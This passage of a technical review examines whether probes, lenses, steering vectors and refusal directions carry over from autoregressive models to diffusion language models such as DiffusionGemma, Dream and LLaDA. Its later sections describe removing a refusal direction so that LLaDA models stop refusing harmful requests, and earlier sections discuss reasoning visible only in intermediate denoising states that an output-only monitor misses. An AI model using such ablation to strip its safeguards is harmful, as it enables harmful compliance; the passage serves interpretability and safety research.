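The experimenters don't mention adding noise in the 56-concept test, so the model apparently received each text complete, even in bidirectional mode. That is realistic for prompts, but not for text the model is still generating. During generation, a probe fitted on clean text would be applied to text with missing words, activations at positions that have no word yet, and average activations that change from step to step.

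Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rate-Resolved Text Evaluation with Masked Diffusion Language Models*, measured how much a probe can recover as more tokens are masked. They masked 10%, 50% or 90% of the tokens in Chinese-to-English machine translations and trained probes on LLaDA's hidden states at the masked positions. One probe predicts the lexical class of the masked token. Another averages the hidden states over the masked positions and predicts whether the translation contains a major error. They also tried a small nonlinear network (an MLP) on the same hidden states.

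| Probe on LLaDA | 10% masked | 50% masked | 90% masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token class, linear (F1) | 0.830 | 0.611 | 0.244 |
| Token class, MLP (F1) | 0.849 | 0.638 | 0.331 |
| Major error, linear (AUC) | 0.659 | 0.652 | 0.523 |
| Major error, MLP (AUC) | 0.737 | 0.691 | 0.568 |

F1 combines the share of true cases found with the share of detections that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. At a low mask rate, the linear probe for token class does nearly as well as the nonlinear one, so linear probing works on a diffusion model not derived from an autoregressive one. At a 90% mask rate, both probes do badly. With only one word in ten visible, the model usually has too little context to identify the hidden word, so most of the loss is not due to the probe being linear.

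The error probe's score barely drops between 10% and 50% masking, while the token probe loses about a quarter of its score. This is probably because a property of the whole sentence can be detected at many positions, and because 50% masking gives five times as many masked positions to average over. Liu and colleagues call the experiment a small sanity check. The error probe's AUC of 0.66 is also weak, so its stability means little on its own. Because the probes were trained on denoising states, a probe fitted on clean text should generally do no better than this.

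The same direction may not work equally well at every denoising step. In *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models*, Lu (2026) fitted linear probes to the final layer of LLaDA's base version over 32 steps, using short WikiText passages with 40% of the tokens masked at the start. A single probe for all steps identified a masked token's part of speech 57.9% of the time at the first step and 60.2% at the last. Accuracy for coarse semantic categories rose from 59.8% to 62.3%. Accuracy for the exact token was only 13.4% to 15.5%, partly because a third of the evaluation tokens never occurred in the probe's training data.

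Lu then fitted a separate probe for each step. At the last step, these probes scored 58.6% for part of speech and 14.6% for the token, slightly below the shared probe, so there is no sign that the relevant directions rotate during denoising. However, this is an easy test because more than half of the text is visible from the start. For most categories of word, the model's prediction also stops changing after three to five steps on average, so it is already settled for most of the 32 steps. Starting from a fully masked passage would be a harder test.

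### Averages that move with the mask rate

Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Clocks*, found that the activations of Dream and LLaDA-1.5 encode how far denoising has progressed, although neither model receives this as an input. They trained a small nonlinear probe at each layer to predict the share of response tokens already filled in from the hidden state at a single position. The probes explained more than half of the variance at every layer of LLaDA, and results for Dream were similar. If progress is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the typical error is about 0.2 or less. Both masked and visible positions carry the signal.

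They also averaged the activations at each of 100 stages of progress. In most layers a single direction accounts for a large part of how these averages differ, often above 90%. This is the kind of offset that can move every score past a fixed threshold. If $\mu_t$ is the average activation at stage $t$, going from stage $t$ to stage $s$ changes a probe's average score by

$$w \cdot (\mu_s - \mu_t).$$

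Moving activations along the direction that tracks denoising progress would not change the output of a probe perpendicular to it. An autoregressive model has no mask rate, so a probe trained on one has no particular reason to align with that direction, but nothing in its training made it perpendicular either.

Part of the movement is a matter of counting. Rulli and colleagues average over all positions in the response, masked and visible together. If masked positions have the average activation $m$ and visible ones $v$, and a share $\tau$ of the response is visible, the overall average is

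$$\mu = (1 - \tau)\,m + \tau\,v.$$

This moves along a straight line as words appear, even if neither $m$ nor $v$ changes. That can't fully explain the shift, because probes restricted to one kind of position still recover the progress and the averages trace a curve. But for a probe that reads only visible words, the shift in the overall average overstates the problem.

The models also use the signal. When Rulli and colleagues replaced the current stage's average with a later stage's average in layer 29 of LLaDA, the model's predictions became more confident. Using an earlier stage's average made them less confident. Random changes of the same size affected the output distribution about half as much and did not consistently raise or lower confidence. After a change in layer 6, later layers mostly restored the original signal.

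The same substitution could serve as a correction for probes. A probe fitted on complete text would compute

$$w \cdot (h - \mu_t + \mu_{\text{complete}}) + b,$$

with separate averages for masked and visible positions. The mask rate is always known and the averages need no labels, so this costs very little. Nobody seems to have tried it with a transferred probe.

It would correct the offset but not restore the missing information. Suppose masking moves the class means in the earlier example from ±1 to ±0.5 and also lowers every score by 1. The AUC falls to 0.76, and at the old threshold the probe detects 31% of the positives instead of 84%. Correcting the offset raises the detection rate to 69% but also produces more false positives, and the AUC remains at 0.76.

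Models also differ in when features emerge during generation. *Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026) tracked sparse-autoencoder features for topic, sentiment and style while diffusion models generated text. In Dream, these features grew only in the last quarter of the denoising steps. In the deepest LLaDA layer studied, about 72% of the growth in sentiment features came in the first eighth. If probes follow the same timing, a sentiment monitor could give an early warning on LLaDA but would have little to detect in Dream until late. Zhou and colleagues attribute Dream's delay to its initialization from an autoregressive model, which is plausible but rests on one converted model.

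### Qwen2.5's probes on Dream

No one seems to have published the counterpart to the Gemma experiment, which would test Qwen2.5's probes on Dream. It would be the harder test because Dream lacks DiffusionGemma's causal pass over the prompt.

On complete text, the layer profiles and the retained one-position shift give some reason to expect Qwen2.5's probes to still rank examples fairly well in Dream. It is more doubtful that their thresholds would still work. A good experiment would fit probes on Qwen2.5, apply them to Dream at several layers, and report both AUC and accuracy at the old threshold, first on complete text and then at rising mask rates. Comparing these results with those of probes newly fitted on Dream would show how much of any loss comes from reusing the old probes and how much from the missing words.

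The results of Liu and colleagues and of Lu support method transfer to LLaDA, which has no source model, though the support is clearer for grammatical and lexical properties than for translation errors. Neither study includes an autoregressive model's score on the same task, so we can't tell from them whether probes work as well on LLaDA as on, for example, LLaMA-3.

### From probes to lenses

A probe needs labels for one concept. A lens needs none, and translates an activation into a ranked list of tokens. The simplest is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. A transformer normally multiplies only its last activation by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ to get a score for each token. The logit lens applies this matrix earlier, at layer $\ell$:

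$$z^{(\ell)} = W_U\, h^{(\ell)}.$$

The result is an estimate of what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. *PatchLens* (2026) cautions that a token ranked highest at layer 10 may disappear in later layers, and that information the model does use may never appear near the top of the list.

The logit lens can fail when a middle layer uses different coordinates from those $W_U$ reads. Suppose a middle layer encodes the prediction "night" as the vector $(1, 0)$, later layers turn this into $(0, 1)$, and the unembedding vector for "night" is $(0, 1)$. At the middle layer, the logit lens gives "night" a score of $(0,1) \cdot (1,0) = 0$ and misses the prediction. The tuned lens addresses this mismatch by applying a trained linear map and offset for each layer before $W_U$, as *LLM Microscope* (2025) explains.

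The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, from Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, computes such a map from the model itself. It measures how a small change at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer $L$, and averages over many texts and positions:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_j^{(L)}}{\partial h_i^{(\ell)}}\right].$$

Here $i$ is the position of the change and $j$ is the position of its effect. The lens multiplies an activation by $J_\ell$, then applies the model's final normalisation, followed by $W_U$. In the example, $J_\ell$ would map $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$, and "night" would get a score of 1.

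$J_\ell$ is an average, so an effect that is positive in half of all contexts and negative in the other half cancels out. The directions that remain have a consistent influence on the output, which is why *An exploration of the J-lens* treats the strongest of them as steering directions.

### The logit lens between denoising steps

Engels and colleagues used the logit lens to examine what DiffusionGemma passes from one step to the next. Besides the tokens on the canvas, the model passes a self-conditioning signal. They could replace this signal with a few likely tokens per position without hurting the benchmark scores. This makes the model more transparent only if people can interpret those tokens.

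They generated responses to 800 user prompts from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, using all 48 denoising steps. At every step and position, they classified the tokens with a probability above 3%. They counted a token as explained if it matched the final token at that position or one up to ten positions away, or if it was among the 50 nearest neighbours of such a token in an embedding matrix. Even in the first steps, more than 85% of the tokens were explained. The intermediate states therefore consist mostly of candidates for the final text, some slightly out of position.

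The criteria are loose, since 20 neighbouring tokens with 50 near-synonyms each allow about a thousand matches per position. That is a small part of a vocabulary of hundreds of thousands, but commas and common words will often match by accident. The other filter, which keeps the top eight tokens regardless of probability, left many more tokens unexplained in the later steps, when one token usually has nearly all the probability and the other seven are close to noise.

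Engels and colleagues use "opaque serial depth" to mean the longest chain of computation between two states that a human can interpret. With 48 steps, this depth is up to 28.6 times that of Gemma 4 if the signal between steps is treated as opaque, but 1.1 times if it is treated as readable.

Some intermediate guesses contain reasoning that the final text doesn't show. When DiffusionGemma was asked to continue a number sequence and write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3, it sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to work out the later terms, and only then replaced it. A monitor that reads only the output would miss this step, which is visible in the intermediate guesses.

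The informal experiments on DiffusionGemma went further, keeping only the most probable token in the signal. With the standard sampler, the model often fell into repeating one token. With 96 steps, a wider temperature range and stricter acceptance of tokens, it performed well, so the sampler seems responsible for most of the earlier loss. Lower-ranked tokens do sometimes matter. When DiffusionGemma wrote a word-level palindrome, its first draft was about falling leaves, while "All for one and one for all" gained probability in the background and eventually replaced it. Deleting the background candidate from the signal prevented the switch.

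These results are encouraging for monitoring, but they are weak evidence that lenses carry over to the inner layers. The self-conditioning signal comes from the model's own output probabilities, so reading it as tokens is close to reading the output. Engels and colleagues had trouble getting the logit lens to work well on intermediate layers and did not know why. They suggest trying the tuned lens.

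### Gemma 4's Jacobian lens on DiffusionGemma

The J-lens did better on inner layers. The informal experiments used WikiText to fit three lenses, one each for Gemma 4, DiffusionGemma in causal mode and DiffusionGemma in bidirectional mode, and used each lens to read both models. The causal lenses average only the effects that causal attention allows, while the bidirectional lens averages effects on every position in the canvas.

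The test tasks, taken from Anthropic's paper, each have a presumed intermediate result, such as the rhyme word a model needs for the next line of a poem. The score is the share of layers and positions where this result is among the lens's top 20 tokens. The experimenters conclude that the lens largely transfers from Gemma 4 to DiffusionGemma. In their poetry example, it shows the rhyme a line in advance in both models.

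The lens result is in one respect stronger evidence than the probe result. A probe tests one direction at a time, while $J_\ell$ maps the whole activation to the final layer, so it can only work on DiffusionGemma if many directions still have roughly their old effect on the output. A word is also very unlikely to land in the top 20 by chance with such a large vocabulary. However, a word that falls from first to nineteenth place still counts in full, so the score can stay high despite a good deal of drift. The tasks are also a favourable sample, because the lens was already known to work on them.

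In bidirectional mode, the lens also found an operand at a position before the operand appears in the text on some problems. A causal model could do this only by guessing the word in advance. When Gemma 4's lens or probes are used on DiffusionGemma, a high score at one token may therefore come from a word further to the right, which makes position a less reliable guide to where a concept appears in the text.

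The J-lens and logit lens results don't contradict each other, because the two methods were subject to different difficulties. The J-lens corrects for the change of coordinates between layers, which the logit lens ignores, and Engels and colleagues studied canvases partway through denoising. Fitting separate J-lenses at early and late denoising steps would show which difference matters more.

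## Steering vectors for concepts

Steering a diffusion model with a direction from an autoregressive model is a stronger test of direct transfer than probing with one, because the text changes as intended only if the diffusion model uses that direction. The informal experiments on DiffusionGemma tested this for 11 concepts, and the experimenters conclude that steering, too, largely transfers from Gemma 4.

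### Gemma 4's directions in DiffusionGemma

The concepts, which include happiness, come from a 2023 paper by Andy Zou and colleagues on representation engineering, which means reading and controlling a model through directions in its activations. For each concept, the experimenters computed a difference of means at the last token of the text, separately for Gemma 4, DiffusionGemma with causal attention, and DiffusionGemma with bidirectional attention.

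They then added each direction at layers 9 to 19 while a model continued a neutral prompt, once with a positive sign and once with a negative one. A blinded judge saw the two continuations in random order and had to pick the positively steered one, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag rate DiffusionGemma's output quality below Gemma 4's, but this shouldn't bias the test, because both continuations in each comparison come from the same model.

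The experimenters added the direction over the last 80% of the prompt positions, which DiffusionGemma processes much as Gemma 4 does. The comparison is fair because each model processes the prompt once and receives the same amount of steering. But the vector affects the canvas only through the stored keys and values, so the result is weak evidence about steering the noisy canvas directly, where Gemma 4's vectors might work less well.

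A forced choice is also a lenient measure. Suppose that a continuation's score for happiness varies with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the means under positive and negative steering differ by $D$. If the scores follow a normal distribution and the judge always picks the happier text, the accuracy is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{D}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right).$$

With $D = 4\sigma$, this is 99.8%. A vector that lost half its effect would still give 92%, and so would one that made texts gloomier when subtracted but did nothing when added. The judge's choice also doesn't measure fluency.

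Using eleven neighbouring layers makes the test more robust, because a concept that DiffusionGemma processes a few layers earlier or later than Gemma 4 would probably still fall within the range. But it means the result can't show which layers still work.

### Choosing positions, steps and layers

Because a diffusion model recomputes every position at each denoising step, the researcher has to decide in which of these passes to add the vector. Wang and colleagues cover the options with one formula, which for position $i$ at step $k$ amounts to

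$$h'_{i,k} = h_{i,k} + \alpha\, m\, s_{i,k}\, v.$$

Here $v$ is the direction, $\alpha$ is the strength and $m$ is a scale for the feature. The switch $s_{i,k}$ is 1 where the researcher adds the vector and 0 elsewhere. It can be 1 at all positions or only at those still masked, and it can change from step to step.

Each pass in Dream or LLaDA starts again from the tokens, so a vector added in one pass affects the next only by changing which tokens the sampler keeps. Adding the vector in thirty passes therefore doesn't make it thirty times as strong. In DiffusionGemma, the self-conditioning signal could also carry over some of the effect.

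In the earlier example, the last step starts from "The lake □ □ this year", so steering at this step can change only the two missing words. Zhou and colleagues prove more generally that a vector added at a visible position has no direct effect on the word there, which is already fixed, and can only influence other positions through attention.

This suggests steering only the masked positions, which is reasonable for LLaDA but not for Dream. Because of the one-position shift, Dream predicts "froze" at the position of "lake", which is visible. A vector added only at the two blanks would directly steer the predictions of "early" and "this", but "this" is already in place, and the prediction of "froze" would not be directly steered. Steering all positions avoids the problem. Wang and colleagues did so for Dream and steered only the masked positions in LLaDA.

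In *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025) found that most of a refusal direction's effect in LLaDA comes from early denoising steps and prompt positions.

The best layer for a probe may not be the best layer for steering. Zhou and colleagues compared the two in MDLM and SEDD, diffusion models with 124 million parameters each. The models share an architecture and training data, but MDLM learns to fill in masked tokens, while SEDD learns ratios between the probabilities of different texts. In MDLM, a sentiment probe works best at layer 8, but steering layers 5 to 7 moved the share of positive texts by 74 percentage points, compared with 60 for layers 9 to 11. In SEDD, steering worked better in later layers, with 91 points for layers 8 to 10 and 39 for layers 5 to 7. Steering tests are therefore a better guide than probe results to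 which layer suits a transferred vector.

### Steering with each model's own features

Wang and colleagues compared steering between Dream and Qwen2.5, and between LLaDA and LLaMA-3. They took their vectors from sparse autoencoders trained separately on each model, so the comparison tests whether the method transfers. The models continued neutral openings such as "I once heard that" by 30 tokens, with and without steering. The diffusion models used 30 denoising steps.

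The overall score combines two measures. $C$ is the rise in a concept score, normalised so that it usually lies between −1 and 1. $P$ is the relative fall in perplexity from $p_{\text{before}}$ to $p_{\text{after}}$:

$$P = \frac{p_{\text{before}} - p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}, \qquad S = C + 0.3\,P.$$

Steering usually makes text less predictable, so $P$ is usually negative. For Dream, the table uses the dictionary trained on masked positions.

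| Layer | Concept gain $C$, Qwen2.5 | Concept gain $C$, Dream | Score $S$, Qwen2.5 | Score $S$, Dream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 14 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 23 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 27 | 0.03 | 0.29 | −0.02 | 0.29 |

Dream's best result comes from a second dictionary, trained on visible positions, which gives $0.33 + 0.3 \times 0.18 \approx 0.38$ at layer 27. Qwen2.5 scores $0.03 - 0.3 \times 0.19 \approx -0.03$ at the same layer, which matches the published −0.02 up to rounding. At layer 14, Qwen2.5 scores higher, with $0.22 - 0.3 \times 0.26 \approx 0.14$ against Dream's $0.22 - 0.3 \times 0.37 \approx 0.11$. Having two dictionaries gives Dream two chances to outscore Qwen2.5 at each layer, but the masked-position dictionary alone scores higher than Qwen2.5 at five of the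 six layers.

Wang and colleagues conclude that steering often works better in diffusion models than in autoregressive ones, with scores typically two to ten times as high in deep layers. The comparison of Dream with Qwen2.5 doesn't support that range. Dream's score is 1.6 times as high at layer 23, and the ratio at layer 27 is meaningless because Qwen2.5's score is negative. Dream's concept gain is larger than Qwen2.5's only in the two deepest layers. In the first three layers of the table its gain is smaller, and it scores higher only because steering damages its perplexity less.

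LLaDA also scores higher than LLaMA-3 in some layers, scoring 0.20 against 0.04 at layer 26. At layer 1, LLaMA-3 scores −2.29, which implies that perplexity rose about ninefold. $P$ can't exceed 1 but has no lower limit, so a few badly degraded continuations can dominate an average.

Perplexity is also a poor measure of quality for LLaDA. When Zhou and colleagues steered LLaDA strongly, it produced repetitive text, which has low perplexity because it is easy to predict. Lower perplexity should go with higher fluency, but across their experiments the rank correlation between perplexity and judged fluency was −0.88 for Dream and +0.21 for LLaDA. The scores for Dream are therefore more reliable.

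A larger problem is that the models don't receive the vector the same number of times. If each generates 30 tokens, Qwen2.5 receives it 30 times, once per new token. Dream receives it at all 30 positions in all 30 steps, or 900 times, not counting the prompt. LLaDA receives it only at blanks, or $30 + 29 + \dots + 1 = 465$ times if it fills one blank per step. These additions don't accumulate in the activations, but they give the vector more chances to affect the output. Qwen2.5 has to choose each word in order, whereas in Dream and LLaDA the vector can make the model more confident of a concept word at any blank at each step, and a sampler that keeps the most confident predictions will then favour that word.

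The steering strengths may differ as well. The main text describes the same range of $\alpha$ for all models, but an appendix lists a strength of 2 for Qwen2.5 and 3 for most of the Dream settings. Each model also has its own dictionary, so the comparison involves different concepts, and some may be easier to steer towards than others.

An experimenter could address the dose problem by lowering $\alpha$ in Dream until steering raises perplexity as much as it does in Qwen2.5, then comparing the concept gains. Steering Dream at only some steps or positions would also help. Wang and colleagues tried fewer positions, but give only sample outputs. In one, adding an audio feature at five positions per step turned the start of a story about a distant galaxy into a sentence about adjusting the sound. Dream may therefore need far fewer than 900 additions, although one example can't establish that.

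### When topic, sentiment and style form

Adding a steering vector after the topic is set may damage the text without changing the topic. Zhou and colleagues therefore measured when features for sports topics, positive sentiment and style become active during generation. For style, they tracked formality in MDLM and SEDD, and informality in LLaDA and Dream, which write formally by default.

They generated 5,000 texts per model, kept those in which a classifier confidently detected the attribute, and recorded the average activation $a$ of 20 relevant features at every step. After dividing the run into blocks, they computed each block's share of the total growth:

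$$f_b = \frac{\max\left(0,\ a_{\text{end of }b} - a_{\text{start of }b}\right)}{\sum_{b'} \max\left(0,\ a_{\text{end of }b'} - a_{\text{start of }b'}\right)}.$$

In the deepest layer studied in MDLM, topic features complete half their growth in the first 2% of the run (22 of 1,024 steps), while sentiment features take 23% of the run. The first eighth of the run accounts for 71% of topic growth in MDLM and 75% in SEDD. In LLaDA, the first eighth accounts for most of the growth in sentiment but only 27 to 35% of the growth in topic and style.

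Zhou and colleagues' sampling settings may explain Dream's late growth, in the last quarter of the run, more simply than its autoregressive origin does. They gave Dream 256 steps to write 64 tokens, while LLaDA had 64 steps for 64 tokens. With the entropy-based ordering they used, Dream's public sampling code in effect divides the number of blanks by the number of steps left, rounds down, and fills that many blanks. At the first step this is $64/256 = 0.25$, which rounds down to zero. The result stays below 1 until 64 steps remain, so the sampler fills no blanks before then. From then on, it fills one per step.

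If they used this code unchanged, Dream's input stayed the same for the first 192 steps, and so would its activations, because Dream carries only tokens from one step to the next. Those 192 steps are exactly three quarters of the run, and unchanged activations would explain why growth over that period was zero for every attribute and layer. A gradual process would be unlikely to show no growth at all with 48 of the 64 words already in place.

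Repeating the measurement with 64 steps would settle the question. Until then, Dream's late timing is poor evidence about what a converted model inherits, and it gives no reason to expect that a sentiment probe would detect little in Dream until late in generation.

### Adaptive and uniform schedules

Zhou and colleagues used these profiles to set the steering strength at each step. Their uniform schedule keeps the strength constant. Their adaptive schedule multiplies the strength in block $b$ by $f_b / \max_{b'} f_{b'}$, so steering is strongest where the attribute grows fastest and zero where it doesn't grow.

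The reasoning behind this treats steering as a budget. Suppose that a small push of strength $\alpha_t$ at step $t$ moves the attribute by $s_t \alpha_t$ and disturbs the model's output distribution by $\tfrac{1}{2} c_t \alpha_t^2$. The cheapest way to reach a target $E$ solves

$$\min_{\alpha_t \ge 0}\ \frac{1}{2}\sum_t c_t \alpha_t^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_t s_t \alpha_t \ge E,$$

and the solution has $\alpha_t$ proportional to $s_t / c_t$. Take four steps with $c_t = 1$, sensitivities $s_t$ of 3, 1, 0 and 0, and a target of 4. A uniform strength of 1 reaches the target at a cost of 2. Strengths of 1.2, 0.4, 0 and 0 also reach it, at a cost of 0.8. The quantities $s_t$ and $c_t$ are hard to measure in a real model, so Zhou and colleagues use the growth of the features as a stand-in for their ratio.

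The table gives average results over the three attributes. Control is a classifier's average confidence, in percent, that the text has the desired attribute, and fluency is a language model's rating from 1 to 5. The first two methods steer with sparse-autoencoder features. The plain vector is a difference of means, scaled to length 1 and added at every step.

| Model | Unsteered: control, fluency | Uniform | Adaptive | Plain vector |
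|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 34.2, 2.32 | 89.5, 2.06 | 89.1, 2.15 | 69.9, 1.34 |
| SEDD | 33.4, 2.23 | 97.7, 2.00 | 89.1, 2.17 | 97.1, 2.12 |
| LLaDA | 35.1, 3.56 | 95.0, 2.56 | 84.8, 2.97 | 52.8, 3.41 |
| Dream | 30.8, 3.75 | 99.5, 2.05 | 98.8, 2.21 | 95.5, 2.96 |

The adaptive schedule has the clearest benefit in MDLM, where average perplexity is 59.7, compared with 86.3 for the uniform schedule, and control is almost the same. In SEDD and LLaDA, adaptive steering gives better text but about nine to ten points less control, so these averages alone don't show which schedule is better.

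When Zhou and colleagues compared the schedules at equal control, adaptive steering gave better quality in 82.2% of cases. At equal quality, it gave more control in only 46.7%. Ties may partly explain the lower figure, because both schedules often reach nearly 100% control, but a schedule with a better trade-off everywhere should do better in both comparisons. At equal $\alpha$, adaptive steering did at least as well on quality in 97.5% of cases. This is expected because its weights never exceed 1, so the same $\alpha$ means a smaller total dose. A practical advantage of adaptive steering is that it is less sensitive to the choice of $\alpha$. Using one value for all attributes and combinations lowered control by at most 1.2 points on average in any model, compared with up to 9.2 for uniform steering.

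The theory predicts that attributes with more concentrated growth benefit more from the adaptive schedule. The order of the three attributes matches this prediction exactly in MDLM, SEDD and LLaDA, and partly in Dream. Zhou and colleagues estimate the probability of a match this good by chance at about 0.7%. However, they measured the benefit by perplexity for MDLM and SEDD and by fluency for LLaDA. If fluency is used for all four models, only LLaDA matches exactly, and the same calculation gives a probability of about 5.6%.

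Dream also accounts for the four conditions, out of 28, in which adaptive steering had no quality advantage over the next-best schedule based on the same features. If Dream's sampler did nothing for the first 192 steps, uniform steering did no harm during those steps, so there was little damage for the adaptive schedule to avoid. When Dream was steered towards several attributes at once, average fluency was lower with adaptive steering (1.34) than with uniform steering (1.69).

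### Plain vectors in Dream and LLaDA

Dream can score high on control while producing unusable text. With sparse-autoencoder features and a uniform schedule, the classifier assigned 100% confidence to the sports topic, but the text had a fluency of 1.01, the rating for incoherent gibberish. The adaptive schedule raised fluency only to 1.19. Zhou and colleagues apparently limited only perplexity when choosing the steering strength for Dream, and incoherent text can stay within that limit. The plain vector did much better, with 95.7% control and a fluency of 2.95. The simpler method, developed on autoregressive models, can therefore work better than the more elaborate one on a converted model.

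The plain vector seems much weaker in LLaDA. It raised positive sentiment from 69.1% to 91.0% without loss of fluency, but sports only from 13.9% to 28.6% and informality from 22.2% to 38.8%. This may be due more to the range of strengths tested than to the model. The best strength was 19 for all three attributes, and the search stopped at 20. Fluency had barely fallen by then, from 3.56 to 3.42 for sports and 3.25 for informality, so LLaDA could probably have tolerated stronger steering. The search should have continued until the text became clearly less fluent.

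Prompting, which Wu and colleagues found to be the best way to steer Gemma 2, did less well here. Instructions such as "Write about sports:" gave an average control of 63.6% in LLaDA and 54.1% in Dream. On sentiment in Dream, the plain vector gave 98.0% control and a fluency of 3.63, compared with 80.3% and 3.50 for the prompt. On sports, the prompt gave more fluent text than the vector but only 61.5% control. The prompts were minimal instructions placed before openings like "I think this is", so a more careful prompt might have narrowed the gap.

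## Refusal directions

Topics and sentiments appear throughout a language model's pretraining text, but the model learns to refuse requests mostly in post-training. Studying refusal therefore tests whether a diffusion model also represents one of its own behaviours along a direction, and whether that direction has any meaning in another model. The work on autoregressive models starts from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which found that the difference between a chat model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests gives a direction that largely controls refusal. Removing this direction from the residual stream makes the model refuse less, and adding it makes the model refuse even harmless requests.

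### Different directions with the same effect

Later work has complicated the idea of a single refusal direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 sets of prompts, including dangerous requests, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions with missing information. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, well above the roughly 0 expected of unrelated directions, but a few pairs were nearly perpendicular.

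Adding any of the 11 directions had almost the same effect on how often the model refused, for both harmful and harmless requests. The refusals differed mostly in style. However, with the safety direction removed, the model still refused some incomplete or impossible requests. Using sparse autoencoders, Joad and colleagues found a core set of features shared by many kinds of refusal and others specific to one kind. A single direction therefore describes how to control refusal better than it describes how the model represents refusal.

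*What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) compared the difference-of-means refusal vector with two kinds learned by gradient descent. The vectors' pairwise cosine similarities were only 0.10 to 0.42, but they acted through largely the same connections in the network, with an overlap of roughly 90% or more. They worked mainly by changing what attention heads copy between positions (the values), and hardly at all by changing which positions the heads attend to. Freezing every attention score at its unsteered level reduced the effect by less than a tenth.

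A low cosine between two models' refusal directions would not show that the directions have different effects, since even within one model two quite different vectors can have the same effect. To find out, the researcher has to test one model's direction in the other model.

### One direction in LLaDA

Shnaidman and colleagues repeated the procedure on LLaDA, its successor LLaDA-1.5, and MMaDA, a diffusion model that also handles images. They ran each model once on the prompt alone, with no response or masks, and took the difference of means at fixed tokens of the chat template. Removing this one direction during generation eliminated most refusals in the two LLaDA models. MMaDA refused much less often to begin with, so its results are less informative.

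This is good evidence that the method transfers to a model with no autoregressive ancestor, but weaker evidence that refusal in these models is approximately one-dimensional. Joad and colleagues show that removing one direction can suppress safety refusals even when a model has several distinct refusal directions, and Shnaidman and colleagues tested only harmful requests. They also did not remove a random direction for comparison, or test whether adding the refusal direction makes the model refuse harmless requests. LLaDA-1.5 is a further-trained version of LLaDA, so the agreement between the two models is not an independent replication.

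It's also unclear whether the difference-of-means direction represents recognition of harm, the decision to refuse, or both. Shnaidman and colleagues dropped any harmful training request that the model failed to refuse, so every harmful request they kept was also refused.

### Reading refusal before the request

A chat template puts fixed tokens before the request, to mark the start of the user's turn, and more fixed tokens after it. In an autoregressive model, the tokens before the request are useless for this purpose. Causal attention hides the request from them, so at such a position $i$ the activation $h_i^{(\ell)}(p)$ is the same for every prompt $p$, and

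$$\mu_{+,i}^{(\ell)} - \mu_{-,i}^{(\ell)} = 0.$$

In LLaDA, the tokens before the request attend to it. The best position for extracting a refusal direction was still after the request in all three models, but Shnaidman and colleagues also found directions at positions before it that worked about as well. Bidirectional attention must explain this, because the tokens before the request never change and information about the request has no other way to reach them.

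They don't report the cosine between the directions from before and after the request, so these could be the same direction in two places, or two directions with the same effect, like the vectors that Cheng and colleagues compared.

The same reasoning applies to the converted models. Dream's prompt tokens attend in both directions, so its template tokens before the request should also carry information about refusal. DiffusionGemma processes the prompt causally, so the difference at those tokens should be exactly zero, as in Gemma 4. Nobody seems to have checked either prediction.

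All of these readings come from the prompt, before the model has written anything. *Step-Wise Refusal Dynamics in Autoregressive and Diffusion Language Models* (Rahimi, Hirshel and colleagues, 2026) instead tracks refusal-related internal states at every generation step in both kinds of model. In harmful generations, Rahimi and colleagues find what they call incomplete internal recovery, which isn't visible in the text alone. They also conclude that the sampling method affects refusal separately from the learned representations. Two models could therefore represent refusal alike and still refuse at different rates, so a test of representation should look at activations as well as output.

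### From English to Chinese and back

LLaDA's pretraining data is mostly English, Chinese and code. To test whether the refusal direction depends on the language of the request, Shnaidman and colleagues machine-translated their test requests into Chinese and removed the direction they had found with English prompts while the model answered. They then fitted a direction on Chinese prompts and removed it while the model answered English ones. Each direction carried over strongly to the other language, and the best Chinese direction came from nearly the same layer and template token as the English one.

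They also applied the logit lens to LLaDA's intermediate layers. For both English and Chinese prompts, the top predictions in the middle layers were often in Chinese script, while those in the last layers were in the script of the prompt. This is consistent with a representation shared by both languages, but it doesn't show that refusal depends on that representation.

Refusal directions also transfer between languages in autoregressive models. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) describes the same kind of test there, with directions from English and three other languages. In both cases the transfer takes place inside a single model, where the coordinates are the same by construction. This shows that a direction generalises to new inputs, but it gives no reason to expect the direction to work in a different network.

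### The null result in Llama-3

Shnaidman and colleagues took the best refusal direction from LLaDA and removed it from the activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is autoregressive. Neither the refusal rate nor the safety rating of the responses changed measurably. They infer that the direction reflects representations specific to masked diffusion models, and that representations of safety constraints depend on the architecture.

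The experiment can't support that inference. LLaDA and Llama-3 were trained separately, so they need not share coordinates. Copying a direction is possible at all only because both models happen to have activations with 4,096 dimensions. Let $u$ be LLaDA's refusal direction and $r$ Llama-3's own, both of length 1. Removing $u$ from an activation $h$ changes the component along $r$ to

$$r \cdot h' = r \cdot h - (r \cdot u)(u \cdot h).$$

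If the two directions are unrelated, $|r \cdot u|$ is typically about 0.016. An activation with a component of 5 along $r$ and 2 along $u$ would still have a refusal component of about 4.97 after the intervention. Llama-3 would therefore go on refusing as before, even if its representation of refusal differed from LLaDA's only by a rotation.

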